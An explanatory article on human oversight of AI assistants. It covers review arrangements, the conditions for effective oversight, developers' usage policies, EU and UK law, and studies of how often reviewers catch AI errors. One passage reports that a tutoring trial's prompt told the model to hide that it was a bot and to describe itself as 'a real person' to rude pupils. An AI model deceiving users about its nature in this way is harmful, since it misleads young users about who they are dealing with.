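# Human oversight of AI assistants in research, tutoring and sensitive advice

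## What does human oversight of an AI assistant mean?

Human oversight of an AI assistant is any arrangement in which a person can notice, correct or stop what the assistant does. An AI assistant is software that answers questions, drafts text or gives advice in conversation. It usually runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Schools, universities, companies and charities offer these assistants to pupils, researchers and people with legal, medical or money problems. The organisation that offers an assistant is the operator, and the person who types the question is the user. A reviewer is someone the operator assigns to check the assistant's output.

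Researchers often define oversight more narrowly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Gaube and colleagues judge its effectiveness by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. Someone who notices a mistake by chance is not exercising oversight under this definition, because they were not given the task of monitoring the system. Gaube and colleagues had high-risk uses in mind, such as software that looks for bleeding in head scans, and EU law likewise requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. Most assistants that tutor or summarise do less dangerous work, and the purpose of overseeing them is less obvious.

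### Low-stakes but sensitive uses

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports one case from a trial that Google and the maths platform Eedi ran in five UK secondary schools. LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted chat messages to pupils aged 13 to 15, and a human tutor checked each draft. In one draft, LearnLM restated a pupil's answer for the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2. The correct number is 3, and the tutor changed it before the message went out.

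The other two cases are invented but ordinary. A doctoral student asks an assistant to summarise twelve papers on a reading programme. The summary reports a general benefit, although one of the papers found a benefit only among the youngest children. In the other case, a man pastes a letter about an unpaid bill into a debt charity's chat window and asks what "final notice" means.

These conversations are examples of "low-stakes but sensitive" uses, in which a single error usually does little harm, but the user is vulnerable, cannot easily spot errors, or may come to harm as they accumulate. The pupil is young, and the next topic builds on this one. The doctoral student cannot see the mistake without opening the paper, which is the work she hoped to avoid. The man with the letter is worried and may act on the first answer he gets.

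Common advice gives no clear answer on how much oversight to provide when a debt is small but the debtor is frightened. The EU's data protection supervisor accepts lighter approaches for lower-risk processing in its checklist on human intervention (EDPS, 2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a person approve each decision "above a value or for a vulnerable population". The small sum suggests light oversight, but the debtor's state suggests the heaviest kind.

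The stakes can also change during a conversation. If the charity's assistant explains "final notice" slightly wrongly, the man may lose only a few minutes. Three messages later, he mentions that a court form came with the letter and that he has to reply by Friday, so a mistake about the deadline could now make him lose his chance to dispute the debt. Then he writes that he has not slept for days and that his family would be better off without him. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, suggest sorting a chatbot's interactions by consequence. Helping someone find a form may need only periodic human oversight, while approving a reimbursement may need a person in the process. That is sensible for a customer service desk, but an operator who sorted the debt conversation by its opening question would give it the lightest oversight to the end, even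 though the stakes rose partway through.

### The forms of oversight

Operators can put a person at different points in a conversation. The message about 6 and 9 shows what that person can do at each point if the assistant has wrongly produced 2.

Review before delivery means that a reviewer approves, edits or replaces every message before the user sees it. The Eedi tutors worked this way. Because the tutor acts before the pupil reads the draft, she can prevent any harm it could do. However, pupils have to wait for her to review every message, even those that need no changes.

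With live monitoring, the assistant sends its own messages and a person watches the conversations as they happen. If the assistant tells a pupil that a number is 2 when it is 3, a teacher can correct it ten seconds later, provided she is watching his chat and not another pupil's. Her correction comes too late to prevent some confusion, but it can keep him from carrying the mistake into the next question.

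Review after delivery means that a person reads the conversations, or a sample of them, after they end. In tutoring, the reviewer can ask the operator to change the assistant's instructions, which may protect later pupils, but can help the pupil who had the conversation only if the operator can still contact him.

Escalation hands a conversation to a person when it meets a condition the operator set in advance, such as a mention of self-harm. If a tutoring assistant gives a pupil a wrong common factor, the message looks like any other and doesn't trigger escalation. If the pupil then writes that he is stupid and wants to give up, a rule about distress might bring in a teacher, who can address his discouragement and perhaps find the error when she reads back through the conversation.

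The remaining check is the user's own. If the pupil tries to divide 9 by 2 and sees that there is a remainder, no one is harmed. But the Eedi platform opened these chats when a pupil had just answered a question wrongly, so the pupil may well be the person least able to check. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) defines users separately from "oversight personnel", but under the broader definition at the start of this section, a user's own check counts as oversight. It is the only check when an operator has assigned no reviewer.

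Much of the literature describes oversight arrangements in terms of a loop. In AI Forum New Zealand's short guide *Define Human Oversight Points*, a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors in real time, and a human in command shapes how people use and evaluate the system over time. Usage is looser in practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to several fields with different concerns. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the person's responses become training material.

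Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a clearer test: what happens if the person does nothing? She is a gate if no output can take effect without her, and a switch if the output takes effect anyway but she could have changed it. Timing matters less than one might expect. A summary that waits a day for a librarian's approval still passes through a gate, while a teacher who reads a chat message ten seconds after it was sent can only correct what follows. Baum and Laux also count control in advance, where a person sets limits and revises them after seeing how the system behaves. The instruction in LearnLM's prompt never to give the pupil the answer could be this kind of control, if someone revisits it.

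Baum and Laux argue that only the switch is proper oversight, because someone who must click "approve" to keep the process moving is part of the process. This seems too strict for classifying real arrangements, since the Eedi tutors were gates but also read, judged and rewrote. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, though they warn of a conflict between them, so the disagreement is partly about words. They are still right that a compulsory click is no evidence that anyone exercised judgment.

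### What the person is there for

An operator may want a person involved to correct errors, to answer for the result, or to give the user a relationship with another human being. In the legal literature, *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) makes finer distinctions, separating corrective roles (correcting errors, correcting for the situation and correcting bias) from justificatory, dignitary and accountability roles, among others. The choice of role affects practical decisions such as whom to hire. Someone good at comforting a frightened debtor may know neither the subject nor the relevant legal rule. Dinstein and Kim point out that a reviewer who is there for accuracy needs to know the subject, while one who is there to satisfy a legal rule needs to know the rule.

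An oversight arrangement can serve one purpose well and another badly. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed a university statistics course of 159 students for three months. Eight tutors reviewed students' past conversations with a learning assistant, each giving feedback on at least five a week. This gave the course a regular check on the assistant's quality, carried out by people assigned to do it, but it did little for a student who had received a bad answer. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before letting it change the assistant, so the team used it to update the model only once. The logs did not include names, and the tutors complained that they had no connection with the students and did not know whether their work had any effect. Faas and colleagues redesigned the reviewing screen, which made the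 work somewhat more interesting and sociable, but the doubt about its effect remained because the new screen could not link the tutors' comments to the assistant's behaviour.

The Eedi trial did better on human contact. Tutors adjusted the tone of drafts and added personal touches. One said she liked to greet a pupil she had helped before, which the assistant could not do because its prompt contained nothing about earlier sessions. The same prompt instructed the model not to let pupils know that it was a bot, and suggested reminding rude pupils that they were speaking to "a real person". Pupils had learned during the consent process that their tutors might rely on AI, and a real person did stand behind every message. But the screen looked the same whether a tutor was writing alone or checking drafts, so a pupil could not tell which words the tutor had written. Whether that counts as a relationship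 with a tutor depends on what one thinks the pupil was owed, but the answer does not affect how well the tutor catches errors such as a wrong digit.

Oversight can also fail in other ways. The debt charity might hand the distressed man to a volunteer who listens well but never scrolls up to the wrong deadline, so he gets human contact but the error goes uncorrected. Or an adviser might be named under every answer but approve them all unread. The charity would then have someone to blame when things go wrong, but Verfassungsblog (2025) asks whether a human's mere presence in such cases creates accountability or is largely symbolic. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) gives some reason to suspect it is largely symbolic. Participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between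 themselves and the crash. The experiment measured feelings in a staged task, which is very different from a charity's chat service. Still, if a reviewer sees little connection between her approval and the outcome, her name under the answer is a poor basis for holding her accountable.

### When is oversight effective?

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that a person must meet four conditions to be able to do this.

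- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. "Pseudo-options" do not count, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's actions by default. An option that is real but unattractive does count.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what might go wrong and which action would help. She does not need to know everything.
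- *Self-control*: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. This takes attention, so a job too dull for a normal person to stay focused on fails the condition.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests involved.

On their account, someone who meets all of the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Effectiveness also comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. A maths hint presumably needs less effective oversight than advice about a court deadline.

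A role-play held after the Eedi trial gives a rough measure of the load on a tutor who must approve drafts from eight chats at once. Six tutors took part, while six colleagues acted as pupils and opened a new chat every minute until the tutor pressed a help button or the "pupils" saw more than a minute of inactivity. Tutors who wrote everything themselves reached an average of 2.3 simultaneous chats, and those who checked drafts reached 3.5, less than half of eight. The supervised chats in the role-play lasted 5.1 minutes on average, and a typical chat in the trial had about eight turns. At that pace, eight simultaneous chats would produce a draft roughly every ten seconds if half of the turns were drafts, or roughly every five seconds if all of them were.

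The role-play was small and informal, and its stopping rule measured only whether the tutor kept up, which a tutor could do by approving everything unread. So 3.5 is better read as a limit on how many chats a tutor can keep up with. The number in which tutors still catch mistakes could be lower.

Her causal power seems intact, since nothing is sent until she clicks and she can rewrite any draft. Rewriting one makes seven other pupils wait, so the option is unattractive, but it is still a real one. If the operator shortened the queue by having drafts sent automatically after ten seconds, her approval would no longer be required, and she could only intervene before a draft was sent. With eight chats open, many messages would go out before she had reached them.

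The arrangement breaks down on epistemic access. The trial's later audit found factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts, and at least two of the five misstated the answer that the pupil had chosen. In one, the draft said the pupil had answered "Certain", and the tutor corrected it to "Impossible". Nothing in a sentence like that looks wrong, and knowing mathematics hardly helps the tutor catch the error. She has to go back to what the pupil wrote, remember which of eight problems it answers, and compare it with the draft, all within a few seconds.

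Self-control suffers as well. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion among the things that undermine it, and a steady run of good drafts encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The reviewer may care a great deal about her pupils, but if the operator pays her per completed chat, each correction costs her money. Sterz and colleagues give conflicting interests as one reason a person's intentions may not fit the role. Fox Rothschild's *effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of EDPS guidance, has a similar list of conditions, including the authority to act without fear of repercussions. A reviewer whose manager complains about the queue may not feel that she has this authority.

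The tutor formally meets one condition, only weakly meets two, and mostly fails the one most important for catching a wrong digit. Because all four must hold, her goodwill and ability to edit messages cannot make up for her lack of time to read them. Cutting the load to two or three chats would help more than reminding her to be careful. Until then, she has what Gaube and colleagues describe as an illusion of human control, because she is responsible for the messages but lacks the means to prevent the harm.

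## When do laws and developers' terms require a human reviewer?

Google and Eedi put a human tutor between LearnLM and every pupil in their trial. Other operators might prefer to leave the tutor out, because tutors cost money and slow the chat down. Their contracts with the model's developer limit that choice, as does the law, chiefly the EU's AI Act and the data protection rules on automated decisions. Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (ChatGPT) both publish usage policies that their customers must follow, and both rewrote their clauses on human review in the autumn of 2026.

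### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026. In *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), the law firm Marks & Clerk expected lawyers to be more interested in the policy's clause on human oversight than in its new ban on sustained cruelty towards Claude, which was the subject of most headlines.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven areas in which Claude's output can be a "High-risk AI Recommendation". Three of them concern advice. The legal area covers telling someone about their rights or what to do in a specific matter, and preparing documents for them to sign or file. The medical area, which includes mental health, covers diagnosis, interpreting someone's symptoms or test results, and treatment, including drug doses. The financial area covers recommending specific investments and advising a person on their own taxes.

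The other eight areas mostly concern decisions about people: credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status. Under education, the policy includes admissions, findings of academic misconduct, and grading exams (except multiple-choice tests) that determine admission, graduation or a professional licence. The list does not include ordinary tutoring.

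A qualified person with authority to change a high-risk recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches someone who might rely on it or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. For advice, this means review before delivery, so live monitoring and later sampling do not meet the requirement.

A person is qualified if she has the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one for the underlying activity. The previous wording was narrower. ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, from a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from early 2026 that called for "a qualified professional in that field". The new definition seems to let an experienced volunteer at the charity review answers about debt, if local law allows her to give such advice herself. She remains responsible for the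 accuracy of what she approves. The policy doesn't limit how many answers she may have to approve in an hour, so she could have the competence and authority that Sterz and colleagues ask for but no time to read the answers.

The operator must also tell the person clearly that AI helped produce the advice or decision, but need not name Claude. Under a separate rule, the operator of any consumer-facing chatbot, whatever its subject, must tell users that they are dealing with AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface.

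Several common uses fall outside the review duty:

- general information or educational content, such as what a law says or how a treatment works, if the assistant does not apply it to the individual's circumstances
- wellness content on sleep, stress, nutrition or exercise
- help with understanding advice, a diagnosis or a decision that a qualified person has already given, as long as the assistant adds no new recommendation
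- internal drafting, research and summarising that is not itself the recommendation someone receives

The first exclusion depends on whether the assistant applies the information to the person asking. When the man in the debt charity's chat first asks what "final notice" means, he wants general information, and the assistant can answer alone. Once he mentions the court form and asks when he must reply, he wants to know what to do in a specific legal matter. If the assistant keeps answering alone at this point, it breaks the policy.

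Anthropic also waives the review, where the law permits, for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. A partial approval does not qualify. The review is meant to protect the individual, so insurers are responsible for making sure they don't pay claims they don't owe.

Anthropic monitors how customers use its models and can suspend those who break the rules. It may be able to detect that an assistant told someone what dose to take. It would find it harder to establish whether a pharmacist read the answer first, since she would normally do so in the operator's own software. Marks & Clerk doubt more generally that contract terms are a good enough remedy and ask whether governments need to do the enforcing.

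### From consumers to individuals

A short clause in Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) required a professional to review legal, medical or financial advice that a business gave consumers. The policy banned automated decisions about credit, jobs and housing. The June 2024 version allowed these decisions if a qualified professional reviewed them, and added insurance, academic testing and journalism to the list of high-risk uses.

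In August 2025 Anthropic narrowed, or at least clarified, the scope of its requirements. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that they applied when a model's outputs were "consumer-facing", and not to dealings between businesses. That left some awkward cases, such as CV-screening software. A company may sell the software only to employers, but it can still stop an applicant from getting a job.

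Under the 2026 text, the test is instead whether the output advises or decides about a specific individual. The policy now covers the applicant even if she never sees the software, while a company that uses Claude to plan its own stock purchases does not need a reviewer.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit customers from building or offering AI tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review.

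The scope of the first ban depends on where the user lives. Anyone in England may give general legal advice, but US states largely reserve it for lawyers, so a chatbot's advice could need a lawyer's review in Texas but not in England. Anthropic's review requirement is wider because it also covers advice on legal rights that an unlicensed person may lawfully give.

OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement". A doctor who approves every answer is clearly involved, and one who helped write the assistant's instructions and reads fifty conversations a month might be too, depending on how risky the answers are. The clause does not require review before delivery, and an operator using live monitoring or sampling would have a better case under OpenAI's terms than under Anthropic's.

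The second ban covers actions, decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. The areas it names include education, law and medicine. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* saved in November 2025 referred to "high-stakes decisions". The change to "actions" matters because assistants can now carry out tasks as well as answer questions. For example, an assistant's filing of a court form has legal consequences, even if nobody would call it a decision. The clause doesn't require the human reviewer to have any particular qualification.

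### People who consult an assistant for themselves

When a clinic's chatbot, built on Claude, tells a patient how much of a painkiller she can take with her kidney condition, a qualified person must check the answer before she sees it. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude herself at home, there is no clinic to arrange that check.

OpenAI's current ban on licensed advice does not cover her, because she is not offering a tool to "others". The older wording, in a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* saved in October 2025, was less clear. It prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement, but did not specify who had to be providing the advice or to whom. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* treats that clause as one way developers shift responsibility to users. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen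 quoted in the article, thinks people do bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is not their lawyer or doctor.

The ban on automated high-stakes actions is not limited to "others" in this way. If the woman told an assistant to submit an insurance appeal for her, someone would have to review it, but she could apparently be the reviewer.

Anthropic has no express rule for someone in her position, and its requirements for high-risk recommendations probably do not apply to her. They make sense only when one party uses Claude and another receives the result. A literal reading might include her, since the policy counts people on Claude.ai as users, applies its requirements to "anyone who uses our products" to make a high-risk recommendation, and protects any individual who might rely on one. Under that reading, she would have to find a doctor to check the answer before she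 read it, and inform herself that AI had produced it.

There is a reasonable case for not requiring human review when a person at home asks a public app about a dose. She chose to ask a machine, and compulsory review would in practice stop her from using it for this purpose. However, a wrong dose is as risky at home as in a clinic's chat, and she may be no better at spotting the mistake there. An exemption could also let an operator avoid the expense of a reviewer by closing its own chatbot and sending clients to the public app.

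### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law regulates and an outside body must assess, as is the case for some medical software. Or its intended purpose may fall under one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include education, employment, essential services and the administration of justice.

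Annex III omits much of what people ask assistants about. It has no general heading for health advice. Its entry on justice covers systems that courts, or others acting on their behalf, use to research and apply the law. That entry does not cover a chatbot that helps a debtor understand a court form, although a mistake could make the debtor lose the case.

The education entry covers more of what assistants do. It includes systems intended to decide admissions, judge what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. It also includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even when they do so to steer the student's learning and give no formal grade.

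Annex III does not mention tutors, so it is unclear whether this last item covers them. An assistant that explains highest common factors when a pupil asks is not evaluating anyone. One that marks the pupil's answers, estimates what he has mastered and selects his next exercise fits the wording closely, provided he uses it within a school or other educational institution. A homework hint is harder to classify, because the assistant must work out what the pupil got wrong to give a useful one, but it need not record a result or choose what he studies next.

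The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems on 19 May 2026, with a consultation until 23 June, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. Several points in the draft affect how an AI tutor would be classified.

A system's intended purpose helps determine whether the EU AI Act classes it as high-risk. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, must describe what it is for. But Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a guide for businesses, warns that a disclaimer will not keep a system out of the high-risk class if people are realistically going to use it for a high-risk purpose. For example, a company that markets an assistant to schools for tracking progress could not escape the rules by labelling it "for practice only". The guide also notes that even the final EU guidelines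 will not be binding unless the EU's Court of Justice adopts their interpretation.

The Act also exempts systems in Annex III areas that pose no significant risk. According to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, the exemption is for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. Software that tidies the wording of a teacher's finished comments might qualify. But a system that profiles individuals is always high-risk if its use falls under Annex III. An AI tutor that adapts by keeping a running estimate of each pupil's abilities comes close to profiling and may well lose the exemption.

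A school that used a general chatbot to grade final exams could take on the legal duties of a company that makes a grading system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organisation can become a provider by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. Few schools could manage a provider's duties, which include technical documentation, a conformity assessment and registration in an EU database.

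Two articles of the Act divide responsibility for overseeing a high-risk system. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the Act's word for an operator, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Someone who uses an assistant for a personal, non-professional purpose is not a deployer, so the woman at home has no such duty.

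Neither article requires a person to approve each mark or message. Depending on the risk, it may be enough for a teacher to see how a system grades, know where it tends to go wrong and be able to overturn any grade. In Baum and Laux's terms, the Act requires a switch, while Anthropic requires a gate. The Act sets stricter requirements for reviewers' working conditions, since an overworked reviewer can cite the duty to provide support.

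None of this applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, after an amendment postponed them by sixteen months, and those for regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

### Decisions made without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

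Most of what an assistant says, such as a hint or a summary, is not a decision in this sense, because the user decides what to do with it. A final exam grade is different, because it can determine whether a student graduates. A university can avoid a solely automated decision by giving an examiner a real part in the marking, but having her sign a list of machine grades is unlikely to be enough. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when lenders draw strongly on it to accept or refuse customers. A court might take the same view of a suggested grade that examiners almost always confirm.

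The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 and defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Organisations may now make significant decisions this way in more circumstances, provided they inform the person and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. A British university may be able to release a machine's grade first and involve an examiner only when a student objects, so a student who does not realise the grade is wrong would never get a reviewer.

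### Six cases under each regime

The table covers operators who offer the assistant to others and would prefer not to use a human reviewer. The AI Act column describes the rules once the Act's high-risk duties apply. Schools, publishers and professional bodies may set stricter rules.

| Case | Anthropic | OpenAI | EU AI Act | GDPR and UK law on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework hint | No reviewer required | No reviewer required | Unclear; oversight probably required if a school's system evaluates answers to steer learning | No reviewer required |
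| Graded final exam | Qualified person reviews before the grade counts, except for multiple-choice tests | Human review required | Competent person oversees the system and can overturn grades | EU: meaningful human part in the decision, unless an exception applies. UK: human intervention available on request |
| Literature summary | No reviewer required for internal research | No reviewer required | No oversight duty | No reviewer required |
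| General explanation of a drug | No reviewer required | No reviewer required, as the advice is not tailored | Normally no oversight duty | No reviewer required |
| Personal dosage advice | Qualified person reviews before delivery | Licensed professional involved, where such advice needs a licence | Oversight required if the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Normally none, unless the system itself decides the treatment |
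| Draft of a court form | Qualified person reviews before delivery | Licensed professional involved, where drafting needs a licence; human review before the assistant files it | Normally no oversight duty | Normally no reviewer required |

The graded exam is the only case in which every regime provides for a human reviewer. Before releasing each result, a university could probably satisfy them all by having a trained examiner read the script alongside the suggested grade, with the time and authority to change that grade. This would lose much of the saving that makes automatic grading attractive.

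The duty to have a person check the court form comes almost entirely from the developers' contracts. If the debt charity switched to a model whose terms didn't require human review, neither the AI Act nor the rules on automated decisions would normally require it, though legal-practice rules might, depending on the country.

If the Eedi chats had run on Claude or one of OpenAI's models, neither policy would have required a human reviewer like the tutor who corrected the highest common factor of 6 and 9. The requirements depend mainly on how much harm one piece of advice or one decision could do, and a wrong hint does little. A pupil who receives several wrong hints over a term may be worse off than someone who gets one slightly wrong answer about a tax deduction, but only the tax advice is on Anthropic's list.

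A conversation can also move from one row to another, as the debt client's does. An operator relying on the exclusion for general information therefore needs the assistant to recognise the change and withhold its answer until a qualified person has read it. If no qualified person is on duty, the assistant cannot give the advice under Anthropic's terms, so the operator has to decide in advance where to send the client.

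## How often do reviewers catch an assistant's errors?

When a pharmacist checks a clinic chatbot's answers about doses, how much she protects patients depends on how often she notices a wrong dose. The clinic can't work this out from its own records. If she corrected twelve answers last month, the records include those twelve errors but not the ones she missed.

### Planting known errors

Researchers get around this by planting errors. They give reviewers a set of outputs without telling them which ones the researchers know to be wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she treats as wrong. The catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejected every output would catch every error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) call overlooking a mistake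 undercorrection and changing a correct suggestion overcorrection.

An operator could run a similar test on its own staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with guidance from over 100 experts, mentions proposals for "reliance drills" that check whether employees depend too heavily on AI. In a live tutoring chat, the operator would also have to stop any planted error the tutor approved from reaching the pupil.

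It can be hard to score whether a reviewer caught an error. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. For example, a draft about a court form might get both the deadline and the reply address wrong. If the reviewer fixes only the deadline, researchers have to decide whether that counts as a catch. They can avoid this decision by choosing tasks with one right answer, which gives cleaner counts but makes the task less like giving advice.

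### Why a high approval rate proves little

Operators can count the drafts a reviewer approves unchanged more easily than the errors she catches. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 drafts for a tutor to check, and 20 are wrong. She catches 60% of the wrong drafts and needlessly changes 5% of the 980 correct ones. She therefore catches 12 errors, lets 8 reach pupils, and changes 49 correct drafts. In total, she changes 61 drafts and approves 939, so her approval rate is 93.9%.

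Her colleague never checks the maths. He also changes 61 drafts, all of them correct, perhaps to make the greeting friendlier.

| | Tutor who checks | Tutor who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts caught, out of 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong drafts delivered | 8 | 20 |
| Correct drafts changed, out of 980 | 49 | 61 |
| Drafts approved without change | 939 | 939 |
| Approval rate | 93.9% | 93.9% |

A manager who sees only the last row cannot tell them apart, and measuring the size of the edits would not help much. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Common measures in these studies include message length and edit distance, which is how much the text changed between the draft and the message sent. In the Eedi chat about 6 and 9, replacing the wrong 2 with a 3 changes only one character, while a new greeting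 would be a bigger edit that corrects no error.

The first tutor reduces the number of wrong messages from 20 to 8 if she correctly fixes the 12 she catches and adds no mistakes to the 49 messages she changes needlessly. If she added a mistake to a quarter of those 49, pupils would receive about as many wrong messages as they would with no reviewer.

Twenty errors are also too few to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If she catches 12 of them, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The operator would have to plant nearly 400 errors to estimate it to within five percentage points.

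### Comparing the pair with each alone

An experiment on review should compare reviewers who have an assistant with similar reviewers who don't, to show whether the assistant helps or misleads them. It should also include the assistant working without a reviewer, to show whether the reviewers' checking improves the result.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that illustrates why doctors who use a model should be compared with both unaided doctors and the model alone. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who could consult a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. Access to the model seems to have helped very little. But the model alone scored 16 points higher than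 the unaided group, so the doctors who had access to it missed most of the benefit it could have given them.

Later trials found larger benefits for doctors. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians who used GPT-4 for decisions about patient care scored higher than those without it, but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues had the AI give either the first or the second opinion, and both arrangements improved diagnosis relative to conventional resources. Doctors using AI still did not automatically do better than the AI alone in either trial.

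*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known meta-analysis of such results, pooled more than 100 experiments. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two groups' average performance by the standard deviation so that studies with different scales can be compared. Humans with AI did better than humans alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI. The combination did better than the stronger of the two when that was the human, but worse when it was the AI.

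Most of the systems in those experiments were not generative AI, so the result might have been out of date. The same researchers later analyzed only generative systems, using an almost entirely new set of 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*). Humans with AI again did better than humans alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of humans alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so some of the extracted data may be wrong.

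These averages are not catch rates. They cover creative work as well as decisions, and individual results vary enormously. The better of the two is also a high bar, because an operator often doesn't know in advance which one will be better. But the tutor's 1,000 drafts show how the losses can arise. Reviewing makes the output more accurate only if the reviewer fixes more errors than she introduces, and a better assistant leaves her fewer to fix. If only 2 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong, the same tutor would catch about one of them and needlessly change about 50 correct ones. Changes such as a friendlier greeting would do no harm, but if she introduced maths errors into two of those 50, pupils would be better off with the unreviewed drafts.

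A reviewer's ability can change too. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. An operator that tested its reviewers without the assistant in their first week might overestimate their ability a year later.

### Doctors who received wrong answers

Much of the evidence on trained people comes from medicine. Doctors who received wrong advice still reached the right answer in about a fifth to three-fifths of cases, depending on the experiment.

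*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative of these experiments for a reviewer's job. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, most with at least four years' experience since their residency, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone. Then they saw an answer from CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds, and could keep or change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

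The errors in this study were CORA's own, not planted ones. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The counts also let readers separate what happened when CORA was right from what happened when it was wrong.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 | 48 |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 | 31 |

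When CORA was wrong, the physicians gave the right final answer in 31 of 92 decisions, about a third. Before seeing its advice, they had been right in 48 of the 92.

Chanda and colleagues report, more encouragingly, that physicians resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time, or in 31 of the 48 decisions where they had been right at first. This is a fair measure of how well people stick to what they know, but an operator needs to know about all the wrong outputs, including the 44 for which the physician didn't know the answer either. Some of those physicians may have noticed that CORA was wrong and chosen a different wrong answer, so the share of errors noticed could be higher than a third, though noticing those errors would not have helped the patient.

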